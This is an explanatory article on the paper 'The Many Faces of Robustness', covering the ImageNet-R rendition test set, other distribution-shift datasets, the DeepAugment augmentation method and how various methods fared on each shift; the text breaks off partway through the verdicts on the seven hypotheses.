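# "The Many Faces of Robustness": ImageNet-R, rendition shift and DeepAugment

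## The seven hypotheses and the test sets built to decide between them

Image classification means assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. Neural networks do it well on pictures that resemble their training data, but their accuracy often drops a lot on pictures that differ, such as paintings or photos taken in fog, with a different camera or in another country. Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift, and call a network robust if it keeps its accuracy despite the shift.

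*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and eleven colleagues from UC Berkeley, the University of Chicago and Google, investigates which methods make image classifiers robust, and why. The first version was posted in June 2020, and a revised one was published in 2021 at ICCV, a large computer vision conference. Earlier researchers had offered several explanations that could not all be right. The paper states these as hypotheses and introduces new test sets on which they lead to different predictions. The best known is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos, rather than ordinary photographs of the objects themselves.

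### Measuring a classifier

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a dataset that in its usual form has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million labelled training photographs and a separate set of validation photographs for testing. A network gives each picture a score for every class, and top-1 error is the percentage of test pictures for which the highest score falls on a wrong class. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has a top-1 error of 43.5% on the validation photographs. ResNet-50, a later network that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their baseline, has 23.9%.

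The validation photographs were collected the same way as the training photographs, so they give an in-distribution test (also called IID, for "independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses pictures that differ from the training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, in which researchers alter existing images to make them harder, from natural shifts, which use only unmodified images.

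The standard synthetic test is ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 simulated corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions are kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, such as frosted glass, snow or heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked others not to train on them, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles damage that was absent from its training.

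Some corruptions do far more harm than others. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and a plain average of error rates would mix the two without correction. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet. For a network *f* and a corruption *c*, with *E* the top-1 error at severity *s*, the corruption error in percent is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

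The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this number over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet. Its scores on individual corruptions range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. SqueezeNet, a small network, is slightly better than AlexNet on clean photographs, but its mCE is 104.4.

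A lower mCE can reflect better ordinary accuracy rather than greater robustness, though. A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too, even if corruption adds just as many errors as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score that first subtracts each network's clean error, and by that measure they found almost no progress between AlexNet and ResNet. One of the main disagreements became whether gains in robustness are anything more than gains in ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-C is still in use, for example as the large-scale corruption test in Li and Shelhamer's *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026).

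Data augmentation requires fewer resources than the other remedies. Engineers train the network on both the original images and altered copies, hoping it learns features that remain useful under alterations it wasn't trained on. Cropping and mirroring are routine. Robustness researchers also add noise, repaint photographs in the style of artworks, or use AugMix, which mixes random chains of simple operations such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colour levels. DeepAugment, the method Hendrycks and colleagues contributed, makes its copies by passing images through neural networks and randomly distorting the networks' internal computations.

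### Texture against transfer

Around 2019 there was a good case that this kind of augmentation works. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface look of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to human observers and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet, the highest of the four networks.

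Geirhos and colleagues had already tried silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did badly on those too. But silhouettes look very different from photographs, so the networks may have failed for reasons unrelated to texture. The mixed pictures are better evidence because they keep the statistics of natural images.

The team then replaced the texture of every ImageNet training photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust than the ordinary network to every distortion they tried except blurring, although it had not been trained on any of them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower, at 60.2% compared with 76.1%, but training on both sets together and then fine-tuning on the originals raised accuracy to 76.7%. The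 results seemed to support both the claim that networks are biased toward texture and the use of texture-scrambling augmentation to correct that bias.

Taori and colleagues doubted that such gains reach the real world. Comparing 204 models, they found robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. The first version of their abstract, from July 2020, reported "little to no transfer"; by September they had put "often" in front of it. They also objected to the way the field kept score. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Their alternative is effective robustness,

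$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. They obtain β by fitting a line, on suitably rescaled axes, through many models that have no special robustness training. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

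Each camp could dismiss the other's evidence. Geirhos and colleagues had measured robustness with synthetic distortions, which Taori and colleagues considered uninformative. Supporters of the texture explanation could in turn discount results on ImageNetV2, one of the main natural test sets, which is a new collection of photographs gathered by ImageNet's own procedure. Networks lose 11 to 14% in accuracy on it, but nobody could say what had changed in the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of the drop to statistical bias in how the set was built, and estimated a drop of 3.6% after correcting for it. And if a method works by reducing texture bias, there is little reason to expect it to help on photographs with normal textures, so its failure on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence against the texture explanation.

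One existing test set, ImageNet-Sketch, published by Wang and colleagues in 2019, had natural pictures without photographic textures, but it held only line drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted renditions in many styles. They also wanted natural pictures in which only one known factor had changed, because they argued that the existing natural test sets varied several factors at once in unspecified ways.

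### The seven hypotheses

Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), to use the author order of the August 2020 preprint, turned the competing positions into seven hypotheses. Four concern methods:

- *Larger Models*: making a network bigger makes it more robust.
- *Self-Attention*: it helps to add self-attention layers, which let a network combine information from distant parts of the picture.
- *Diverse Data Augmentation*: augmentation can increase robustness.
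- *Pretraining*: it helps to train first on a larger and more varied dataset.

The other three concern robustness itself:

- *Texture Bias*: convolutional networks, the family to which AlexNet and ResNet-50 belong, lean towards texture, and this harms their robustness.
- *Only IID Accuracy Matters*: a network's accuracy on in-distribution data completely fixes how robust it is to natural shifts.
- *Synthetic Does Not Imply Natural* (the preprint has an arrow in place of the words): synthetic interventions, diverse augmentation among them, do not help on natural shifts.

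If *Only IID Accuracy Matters* is true, the four methods can help on natural shifts only by raising ordinary accuracy. If *Synthetic Does Not Imply Natural* is true, augmentation should fail on every natural test set. But if *Texture Bias* is true, augmentation that scrambles texture should help at least on natural images with unusual textures.

Two of the hypotheses are universal claims, which makes them stronger than the published claims they target. Taori and colleagues wrote that current interventions are "often (but not always) ineffective" on natural shifts, and they named training on more diverse data as the main exception to the accuracy trend. One good counterexample would refute either hypothesis but could leave these milder claims standing. The preprint does not attribute *Only IID Accuracy Matters* to anyone in particular, but Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural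 Networks* (2021), which reuses much of the paper, attributes it to Taori and colleagues.

The ICCV version is less schematic. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues test "four overarching classes of methods", the same four as in the preprint, and treat the other three hypotheses as claims from earlier work that the results bear on. They count four new datasets instead of the preprint's three because they promote Real Blurry Images from a side check to a benchmark. The preprint ended by proposing another hypothesis, *Multivariate*, that no single number determines a model's robustness. The final version turns this into advice to test on several shifts at once.

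### ImageNet-R

ImageNet's creators told their annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images those instructions excluded. Each image is still labeled by its object, whatever its style, so a cartoon lighthouse and an embroidered lighthouse both count as "lighthouse".

ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some classes, such as "triceratops", were unsuitable because ImageNet already contains many renditions of them. Others were hard to fill because people draw some objects, such as radiators, far less often than others, such as strawberries. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted mistakes to be glaring and labels to be reliable, and with all 1,000 classes an annotator would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. The selection only partly meets the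 aim of reliable labels, since the class list in the supplementary material still has around thirty dog breeds, including both the collie and the border collie, and both the toy and the standard poodle.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" draws the pictures in ImageNet-R mainly from Flickr, using queries that pair class names with style words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "origami", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". For a query like "lighthouse cartoon", crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the results that were renditions of a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked by hand that each remaining picture was labeled correctly and didn't deserve two labels, though some ordinary photographs still got through. ImageNet-R also includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and an incorrectly collected "pirate ship" class.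 It averages 150 pictures per class. It has no training portion, since models are meant to be trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on renditions.

An ordinary ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, but ImageNet-R uses only 200 of those classes. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue keeps ImageNet's label numbering for ImageNet-R. To score a network, the evaluator discards its scores for the other 800 classes and takes the highest of the remaining 200 as the prediction. Suppose a network shown a plush lobster gives 45% to "teddy bear", 30% to "lobster" and 10% to "hermit crab". Over all 1,000 classes, this is an error. But "teddy bear" is not among the 200, so the prediction becomes "lobster" and counts as correct. If "hermit crab", which is among the 200, had scored higher than "lobster", the network would still be wrong.

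The fair comparison for an ImageNet-R score is the model's score on ImageNet-200, the ordinary validation photographs of the same 200 classes. A score on all of ImageNet would be misleading, because the task is easier with fewer classes. ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% on all of ImageNet but only 7.9% on ImageNet-200. Its error rate on ImageNet-R is 63.9%, a gap of 56.0 percentage points from ImageNet-200. Hendrycks and colleagues use this gap to separate the effect of the shift from a model's general quality.

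The TensorFlow catalogue mistakenly describes ImageNet-R as containing only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify. Hendrycks and others filtered an earlier set, ImageNet-A, this way, but they cannot have done the same for ImageNet-R, because a ResNet-50 classifies about 36% of it correctly.

The images in ImageNet-R have textures and fine detail unlike those of photographs, but nobody altered them to test a network. *Texture Bias* and *Synthetic Does Not Imply Natural* make different predictions for images with both properties, so ImageNet-R can help decide between them. It is also a reasonable test of a vision system, since people recognise scenes in line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in photographs. However, ImageNet-R does not isolate texture. A cartoon changes an animal's proportions, a tattoo has skin for a background, and an origami crane lacks most of the bird's colours.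 A method that helps on ImageNet-R may help with any of these changes.

### StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed

The other complaint about earlier natural test sets was that time, place, camera and much else varied together in them. Hendrycks and colleagues addressed this problem with two datasets that record how each picture was taken. Both include their own training images, so a researcher can hold most conditions fixed and change one.

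StreetView StoreFronts contains images of shop fronts that an object detector cropped out of Google Street View. Each label is the type of business, taken from the matching Google Maps listing with the help of machine learning models and human annotators. Merging near-identical types, such as drugstores and pharmacies, left 20, including bakery, bank, car wash and veterinary care. The 200,000 training images and 10,000 in-distribution test images were all taken in 2019 in the United States, Mexico and Canada with a newer camera system. Four other test sets of roughly 10,000 images each change one condition: the year to 2018, the year to 2017, the camera to an older one, or the country to France.

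Such changes matter in practice. "The Many Faces of Robustness" cites, as motivation, health workers in Thailand who found that a laboratory-tuned system for detecting diabetic eye disease did worse in their clinics. But a change in one recorded variable, such as the country, can alter several things in an image. French streets differ from North American ones in both architecture and shop front design, and the dataset offers no way to separate the two.

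Each copy of StoreFronts could also exist for only 30 days, which the authors give as the reason they tested only augmentation methods on it. Larger models, self-attention and pretraining were therefore never tested on the change of country. Outsiders have not been able to run those tests either, as the data appears never to have been released. The 2020 preprint stated that the authors could not release it at that time, and Basart's thesis of December 2021 repeats the sentence. The March 2025 copy of the project's code repository in Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment* has downloads for ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images and code for DeepFashion Remixed, but nothing for StoreFronts.

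DeepFashion Remixed covers changes in how clothes are photographed. It regroups images from DeepFashion2, an existing collection of clothing photographs, by four recorded attributes. Size is the share of the picture that the garment fills, occlusion is how much of the garment is hidden by something else, viewpoint is the position of the camera relative to the garment, and zoom is how far the camera is zoomed in. The 48,000 training images have medium size, medium occlusion, a side or back view and no zoom. Eight test sets each change one attribute: small or large garments, slight or heavy occlusion, frontal views or clothes that nobody is wearing, and medium or large zoom. The paper is inconsistent about viewpoint, since its results list side and back views, the training condition, as one of the shifts.

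A photograph can show trousers and a vest at once, so top-1 error does not fit this dataset. It uses mean average precision (mAP) instead, for which higher is better. For each of the 13 types of clothing, the evaluator ranks all test pictures by the network's score for that type. At each picture that contains the garment, the evaluator calculates what fraction of the pictures ranked so far, including that one, contain it. The average of these fractions is the average precision for that type. If only two pictures contain a skirt and they rank first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision for skirts is 0.83. The mAP is the mean over the 13 types.

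Neither dataset changes texture the way ImageNet-R does. A method that helps only by reducing texture bias should therefore help little on either, so the two datasets test whether success on renditions generalizes to other shifts.

### Real Blurry Images

Real Blurry Images directly tests the link between synthetic and natural shifts. It contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found by searching Flickr for the class names together with the word "blurry". ImageNet-C has four simulated kinds of blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. One can therefore rank networks by their errors on the simulated blurs and check whether they rank the same way on the real photographs. Both sides of this comparison involve blur, whereas earlier comparisons set simulated noise and fog against natural changes of an unrelated and often unknown kind.

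The test set has only 1,000 images, so an error rate near 55% has a margin of about plus or minus three points, which is too wide to reliably rank methods with similar error rates. The set also covers only blur. Agreement on blur would support using ImageNet-C for that family of corruptions, but ImageNet-C's snow, frost and fog would still have no natural counterpart.

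## DeepAugment: how it works and what it gains

DeepAugment randomly alters neural networks that take in one image and output another, then uses their outputs as augmented training images. Most other augmentation methods change an image's pixels directly.

### Distorting images with damaged networks

DeepAugment uses two existing networks, EDSR and CAE, a choice Basart and colleagues describe as arbitrary. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. CAE compresses a picture into a compact code and reconstructs the picture from it. When undamaged, both networks output a picture that looks much like the input.

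DeepAugment distorts both the weights, which are the numbers a network learned in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The weight distortions include negating weights, setting them to zero, and flipping or transposing them. For the activations, the options include dropout (setting a random share to zero), reversing the sign of a random selection, flipping them, and applying GELU, a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. For each of the two networks, the procedure is:

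1. Load the clean weights and apply a random subset of the weight distortions.
2. Pass an image through the network, with randomly chosen activation distortions at different layers.
3. Save the output with the original image's label.
4. Before the next image, with probability 0.05, return to the clean weights and draw new weight distortions.

Each set of damaged weights therefore processes about 20 images in a row on average, and a run over all of ImageNet uses roughly 64,000 sets. The activation distortions change with every image, so two images that share weights are still distorted differently. Because each redraw starts from the clean weights, damage doesn't build up over the run. Each network produces one distorted copy of ImageNet, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean set together.

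The copies differ from the originals in colour, contrast and fine texture, but an object such as a lighthouse usually remains recognisable. Texture therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the class, as in Geirhos and colleagues' stylized pictures. The objects remain recognisable partly because a convolutional layer computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of the input and uses the same weights at every position. Damaged weights change every patch in a similar way but leave the object's outline roughly where it was. EDSR also has shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block, so much of the image gets through even if the block's weights are zero. Basart and colleagues claim that the content survives, and they support this with sample pictures rather than a measurement.

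DeepAugment's copies may differ more from the originals when the images are small. Yoo and Yoon (2025) measured the pixel distance between originals and augmented copies in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. Many of DeepAugment's copies were close to the original on ImageNet, but almost none were on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. They argue that an augmentation needs such close copies to help consistently across different kinds of shift. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) enlarged small images before applying DeepAugment.

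### Noise2Net

Basart and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no trained image-to-image network. Noise2Net consists of four blocks in a row, each of which computes

$$\mathrm{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon \cdot f_\Theta(x)$$

where *x* is the block's input, *f* is a small convolutional network with random weights Θ, and ε sets the strength of the distortion. With ε at 0 the image would pass through unchanged. Basart and colleagues draw ε at random between 0.375 and 0.75. The input always remains part of the sum, so the picture stays recognisable even though *f* has learned nothing about images. The random weights change with every minibatch, the small group of images that a classifier processes in one training step.

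A damaged EDSR or CAE would apply the same distortion to every image in a minibatch, so Basart and colleagues fed those networks one image at a time and prepared the copies before training. Noise2Net uses grouped convolutions to distort a whole minibatch in one pass, each image differently, and is fast enough to run during training. For example, it stacks the red, green and blue channels of five colour images into one block of 15 channels, then divides the block into five groups, one per image. Each group has its own random filters, which use only that group's channels. With filters three pixels square and three output channels per image, that takes 81 weights per image, or 405 in total. An ordinary convolution from 15 channels to 15 would have 2,025 weights and would blend the five images together. In the published pseudocode, the images in a minibatch share one value of ε, so they differ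 in the kind of distortion but not in its set strength.

### Results by component

Basart and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on different combinations of these copies. They report ImageNet-C results only for the versions without Noise2Net.

| Distorted copies added to ImageNet | ImageNet-200 error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
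| EDSR | 7.9 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| CAE | 7.6 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| EDSR and CAE (standard DeepAugment) | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2 | 57.6 | – |
| All three | 7.4 | 56.0 | – |

EDSR's copies help more on corruptions, and CAE's help more on renditions. Using both is better than either alone on both tests, but some of the gain may come from the additional training images rather than the greater variety of distortions. Noise2Net and standard DeepAugment differ by 0.2 points on ImageNet-R, which is too small to mean much on 30,000 images. On renditions, at least, the benefit therefore doesn't depend on what EDSR and CAE learned in their own training.

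DeepAugment's gains on ImageNet-C vary by corruption. It lowers the corruption error from between 80 and 83 to about 50 for the three kinds of noise and from 77 to 48 for pixelation, but only from 80 to 76 for zoom blur. A network's original purpose doesn't reliably predict which corruptions its image copies will help with. CAE is a compression network, yet training on its copies doesn't reduce the error on JPEG compression (78, compared with 77 for the baseline), while training on EDSR's copies reduces it to 67.

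AugMix does better on some corruptions that DeepAugment handles poorly. It lowers the zoom blur error to 64 but leaves the noise errors between 66 and 68. Together the two methods reach an mCE of 53.6, lower than DeepAugment's 60.4 or AugMix's 65.3. The combination is slightly less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, with an error of 24.2%, compared with 23.9% for the baseline and 23.3% for DeepAugment alone.

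### The comparison with 1,000 times more data

"The Many Faces of Robustness" states in its abstract that DeepAugment "outperforms models pretrained with 1000× more labeled data". The comparison is with a ResNeXt-101, which is a larger network than ResNet-50. Its developers pretrained it on about a billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The "1000×" is rounded, since a billion is nearly 800 times ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

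DeepAugment can be compared fairly with Instagram pretraining on the same network, a ResNeXt-101. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary network has an mCE of 66.7. Pretraining lowers it to 51.7, while DeepAugment with AugMix lowers it to 44.5 without adding new photographs. The augmented network does better than the pretrained one on 13 of the 15 corruptions and worse on fog and brightness.

The claim fails on the other tests. The pretrained network has an error rate of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 47.9% for the augmented one, though it was pretrained on images from Instagram, which contains many renditions. It is also more accurate on clean photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, its accuracy is 45.4%, compared with 11.5% for the augmented network. In the body of the paper, Basart and colleagues limit the claim to corruption robustness,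 which their results support, but that result comes from using DeepAugment and AugMix together.

### Do the augmentations resemble the test?

Basart and colleagues note that the augmentations in AugMix and DeepAugment are "disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions", meaning that neither method trains on the operations used in the test. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argue that this is not enough, because two different operations can produce similar-looking images. They trained each classifier on small pictures with one type of augmentation and tested it on motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating the pictures helped, but changing their colours did not. The training procedure overlays altered copies of a picture, and shifted copies look blurred when overlaid.

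To measure such resemblance, they describe each transformation *t* by the average change *f*(*t*) that it causes in the last hidden layer of a classifier. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

where *A* is a large sample of the method's augmentations and the second term is the average over random versions of the corruption. They take the minimum because a classifier can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with error for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

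Mintun and colleagues then built a second test from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and plasma noise, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would find it about as hard. They chose the corruptions before looking at how different augmentation methods performed. The figures are plain average error rates:

| Network | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) |
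|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pretraining | 38.1 | 39.2 |

On unfamiliar corruptions, DeepAugment's improvement over the baseline shrinks from 11.5 points to 6.7, and the combination's from 17.1 to 9.4, so a little over half of each gain remains. The gain also varies by corruption. The combination cuts error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles, and DeepAugment alone does worse than the baseline on checkerboards.

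The two teams' statements are compatible, because one is about the operations a method uses and the other is about how the resulting images look. But Mintun and colleagues' explanation is less certain for DeepAugment than for AugMix. They showed the link between distance and error for simpler methods, and the main evidence for DeepAugment is its drop on the new test. The results also weaken the comparison with pretraining on 1,000 times more data. The pretrained network loses only about one point on the dissimilar corruptions, so the disadvantage it has on ImageNet-C might shrink or disappear on them. Testing that would require an augmented ResNeXt-101, and Mintun and colleagues tested DeepAugment only on ResNet-50.

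### Cost and successors

Preparing the distorted copies in advance takes time and storage. One part of a ready-made set of CAE images, posted on the research archive Zenodo in March 2026 as *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2*, is 31 GB. The classifier also gets the same copy of a photograph in every pass through the data, whereas AugMix can make a new one each time.

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaced the image-to-image networks with three simple kinds of random transformation: filtering the image, shifting its pixels along a smooth random pattern, and remapping its colours. PRIME chains these transformations at random and blends several results with the original image. For each kind, Modas and colleagues chose the most random distribution possible for a given strength and smoothness, to avoid hand-picking particular distortions.

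With a ResNet-50, PRIME has an mCE of 57.5, compared with DeepAugment's 60.4. Training with PRIME took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Modas and colleagues did not time DeepAugment, which they call "tedious". Their objection that it requires training two large networks overstates the work involved, because Basart and colleagues used existing networks.

DeepAugment remains useful alongside PRIME. Combining the two lowers the mCE to 51.3, compared with 53.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix. On ImageNet-R, the two methods have similar error rates, 57.1% for PRIME and 57.8% for DeepAugment, according to OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet r*, a collection of published results. PRIME's error rate there falls to 53.7% when training also penalises the classifier for giving different predictions on different augmented versions of an image. DeepAugment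 with AugMix is slightly better, at 53.2%.

Robustness can also be improved after training. Many networks rescale their activations using averages computed on the training images. Schneider and colleagues recomputed those averages on the corrupted test images, which lowered the mCE of DeepAugment with AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4. This requires several unlabelled images with the same corruption, so it suits a camera in steady fog better than a single damaged photograph.

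### DeepAugment in recent comparisons

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), set up a public ranking of robust classifiers. DeepAugment is fourth of 12 on ImageNet corruptions, with an accuracy of 52.90%. The only ResNet-50 ahead of it uses NoisyMix, a 2022 method that combines augmentation with added noise, and reaches 53.28%. The top entry, a vision transformer, reaches 67.55%. But the ranking has no entries from after 2022, and the score listed for "The Many Faces of Robustness" matches DeepAugment without AugMix. The two combined reached 58.1% in tests by Modas and colleagues, which would place them third. The combination is first on Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 leaderboard for ImageNet-C, but that leaderboard relies on submissions and omits the better result of DeepAugment with PRIME.

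Recent work still uses DeepAugment for comparison, but simpler transformations have become more common. Siedel and colleagues write that the most corruption-robust models on RobustBench use only rule-based augmentation, which needs no additional network. However, the third-placed method on RobustBench for corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, with 92.17% accuracy, uses super-resolution and autoencoder networks, as DeepAugment does. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) compares seven ways of generating corrupted images for a new robustness method, including colour jitter and added noise, but none uses an image-to-image network.

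Larger pretrained models have since reached much lower error on ImageNet-C than any of these ResNet-50 models. DINOv2, a vision model that Meta released in 2023, has an mCE of 28.2.

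## What each method did on each distribution shift

"The Many Faces of Robustness" compares DeepAugment with the other proposed remedies, mostly by changing one thing about a ResNet-50. Pretraining used ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled pictures in some 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as much data as ordinary ImageNet. For self-attention, small modules called CBAM or SE were added to the network. ResNet-152, with 60 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25.5 million, represents larger models.

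The augmentations include Geirhos and colleagues' Style Transfer, which repaints training photographs in the style of artworks, and speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor near 1. Basart and colleagues also count adversarial training as augmentation. It trains the network on pictures that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network fail. Here, each pixel changes by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

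| Network | ImageNet-R error (%) | Gap (points) | Real Blurry Images error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | StoreFronts error, France (%) | DeepFashion mAP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 2.2 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 62.8 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 11.4 | – | 58.3 |
| Self-attention | 63.2 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 6.9 | – | 55.3 |
| Adversarial training | 68.6 | 43.5 | 71.6 | 1.7 | – | – |
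| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 54.0 | 56.9 | – | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style Transfer | 58.5 | 49.6 | 56.7 | 2.0 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 51.8 | 54.4 | 3.8 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 3.5 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 45.2 | 51.7 | 3.9 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 6.1 | – | 57.1 |

Higher scores are better for ImageNet-A and DeepFashion, and a dash means no result. The self-attention row uses CBAM, except on DeepFashion, where it uses SE.

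### Renditions and blur

Style Transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each lower the error on ImageNet-R by 5 to 6 points, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowers it by 10.7. Speckle noise lowers it by only 1.8 points. The larger network does about as well as any one of the first three methods.

Pretraining on ten times as much data gains only 1.1 points. Taori and colleagues also found that several networks trained on ImageNet-21K had little or no benefit on ImageNet-R after accounting for ordinary accuracy. When they shrank the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, so adding more pictures of the same kind may do little for robustness.

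Self-attention slightly lowers ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R but raises the error of larger networks. Adding SE modules to three of these larger networks raised their ImageNet-R error by 0.3 to 1.6 points, even though it lowered their error on ordinary photographs.

Results are more uniform on blur. Every method except adversarial training lowers the error on both Real Blurry Images and ImageNet-C. The ten networks also rank in nearly the same order on real blur as on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. However, the simulated blurs overstate the gain. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the average error on simulated blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but lowers the error on real blur by only 7 points.

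The four published blur values for ResNet-152 (67, 81, 66 and 74) are mistakenly scaled to AlexNet, while every other row gives raw error rates. This makes the larger network appear to handle simulated blur worse than ResNet-50. The printed average of 58% is correct, since converting the four values back to raw error rates gives about the same average.

### Shop fronts, clothing and ImageNet-A

The ordinary ResNet-50 has an error rate of 27.2% on StoreFronts pictures taken under the training conditions. An older camera or an earlier year raises this by at most 1.4 points, but pictures from France more than double it, to 56.7%. AugMix lowers the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment and Style Transfer raise it by more than two points and also raise the error under the training conditions. "The Many Faces of Robustness" suggests that this may be because augmentation mainly counters texture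 bias, or because current methods are too limited to imitate a change in something like building architecture.

On DeepFashion Remixed, ResNet-50 has an mAP of 77.6 under the training conditions and an average of 55.1 over the eight shifted sets, a difference of 22.5 points. Pretraining raises both scores by 3.2 points, so the difference stays the same. With the other methods, the difference is between 22.1 and 23.4 points. Random Erasure, which imitates occlusion by deleting rectangles from the training pictures, raises the score for heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style Transfer raises it more, to 43.2, although it doesn't hide any part of the picture.

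On DeepFashion, pretraining raises the mAP from 50.5 to 63.0 for clothes that nobody is wearing, about four times its gain under the training conditions. This one large effect is not visible in the averages. For small garments, pretraining adds only 0.6.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the baseline's accuracy of 2.2% is low by design. Pretraining raises it to 11.4%, while no augmentation method gets a ResNet-50 above 4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet does not explain the difference, because it is 77.5% or 77.6% for four ResNet-50s whose accuracy on ImageNet-A is 11.4% with pretraining, 6.9% with CBAM, 6.2% with SE and 3.8% with AugMix.

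### Verdicts on the seven hypotheses

Two of the hypotheses are false as worded. DeepAugment with AugMix has almost the same error as the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200 (8.0% and 7.9%) but a far lower error on ImageNet-R. Ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't completely fix robustness, which refutes *Only IID Accuracy Matters*. The method is also synthetic and the renditions are natural, which refutes *Synthetic Does Not Imply Natural*. The results for the four methods are mixed:

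- *Larger Models* has support on ImageNet-C, Real Blurry Images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but not on DeepFashion.
- *Self-Attention* has support on ImageNet-C, Real Blurry Images and ImageNet-A, but not on ImageNet-R or DeepFashion.
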